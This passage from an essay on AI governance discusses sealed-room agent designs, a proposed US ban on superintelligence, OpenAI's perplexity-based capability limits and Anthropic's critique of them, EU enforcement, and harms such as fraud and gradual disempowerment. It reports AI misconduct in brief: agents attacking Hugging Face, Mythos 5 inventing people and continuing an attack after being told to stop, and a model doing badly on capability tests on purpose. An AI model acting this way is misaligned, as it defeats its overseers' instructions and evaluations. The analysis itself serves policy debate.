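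The proposal would allow imitation learners, which Cohen thinks are much safer. It might also allow agents with short horizons. One of his designs puts an agent in a sealed room with a person. When the person presses the button to open the door, the agent's task ends before the door opens. The agent might be able to predict how its advice will affect the world outside, but it has no incentive to influence those effects, because nothing that happens after the button is pressed can change its score. The drawback is that an agent sealed off in this way can't do work that requires continuous contact with the outside world, such as answering emails or running a warehouse.

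Businesses want agents that can do those things, so the ban would be hard to pass and its boundary hard to draw. An agent that runs a company's advertising for a year plans over a long period towards a goal. Whether the law should forbid it depends on the capability threshold, and the proposal would depend on finding a measure that separates that agent from one that could take over the power grid.

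### Banning superintelligence, or slowing the approach

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems that people already use. Legislators who want to stop a dangerous machine before it exists have to ban something that comes earlier, and the earlier they set the limit, the greater the number of useful machines they outlaw. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This ban is aimed much closer to the step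 that Good's argument about an intelligence explosion depends on.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits instead of a ban. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

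They suggested measuring a model's progress by its perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. Suppose a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words.

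Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so a laboratory could foresee reaching a limit. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticised the measure four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

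GLM-5.3 supports his first point, since it improved on its predecessor without a new base model. A limit based on how well the base model predicts text would have treated the two as equally capable. A developer could also easily game the measure by training a model to predict ordinary prose slightly worse without making it worse at writing software.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most important. Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts what people would write, which is close to measuring how well it imitates them. If Cohen and Hutter are right, imitation is the safer part of a model's training. A laboratory that reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models only through reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter consider more dangerous. It would be better to base limits on what a system can do, such as how long a task it can finish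 or how often it can break into a test network. However, a model that recognised such a test might do badly on purpose.

Any limit also needs someone who can detect when a laboratory has exceeded it. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines. Yet 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. An agreement between laboratories would be weaker still, because it would bind only those that joined.

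### Harms that fall outside both kinds of rule

OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face without breaking any rule against posing as a human. Mythos 5 did invent people, which a properly designed disclosure duty on AI agents would have forbidden. But in a few simulated runs, the model continued its attack even when instructed not to. A disclosure duty is only as reliable as the agent's obedience, so it is unreliable for an agent that has escaped control, which is by definition disobedient.

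Limits on future capability come too late to stop fraud, because fraudsters don't need superintelligence. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, but anyone can download a model that passes for human in a short chat, and no treaty can recall the copies. Banks can do more against fraud by delaying large payments to new accounts and phoning the customer, measures that also work against human impostors.

Both kinds of rule could fail to prevent gradual disempowerment, since it doesn't require any machine to deceive or disobey anyone. A capability limit strict enough to keep machines from doing most people's jobs would prevent it, but the limits now under discussion concern AI that far exceeds human ability, and an employer can replace a payroll clerk with a much less capable system. To protect workers' bargaining power, a government would have to change how it taxes wages and capital, or give people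 a claim on the machines' profits that the owners couldn't later take away.
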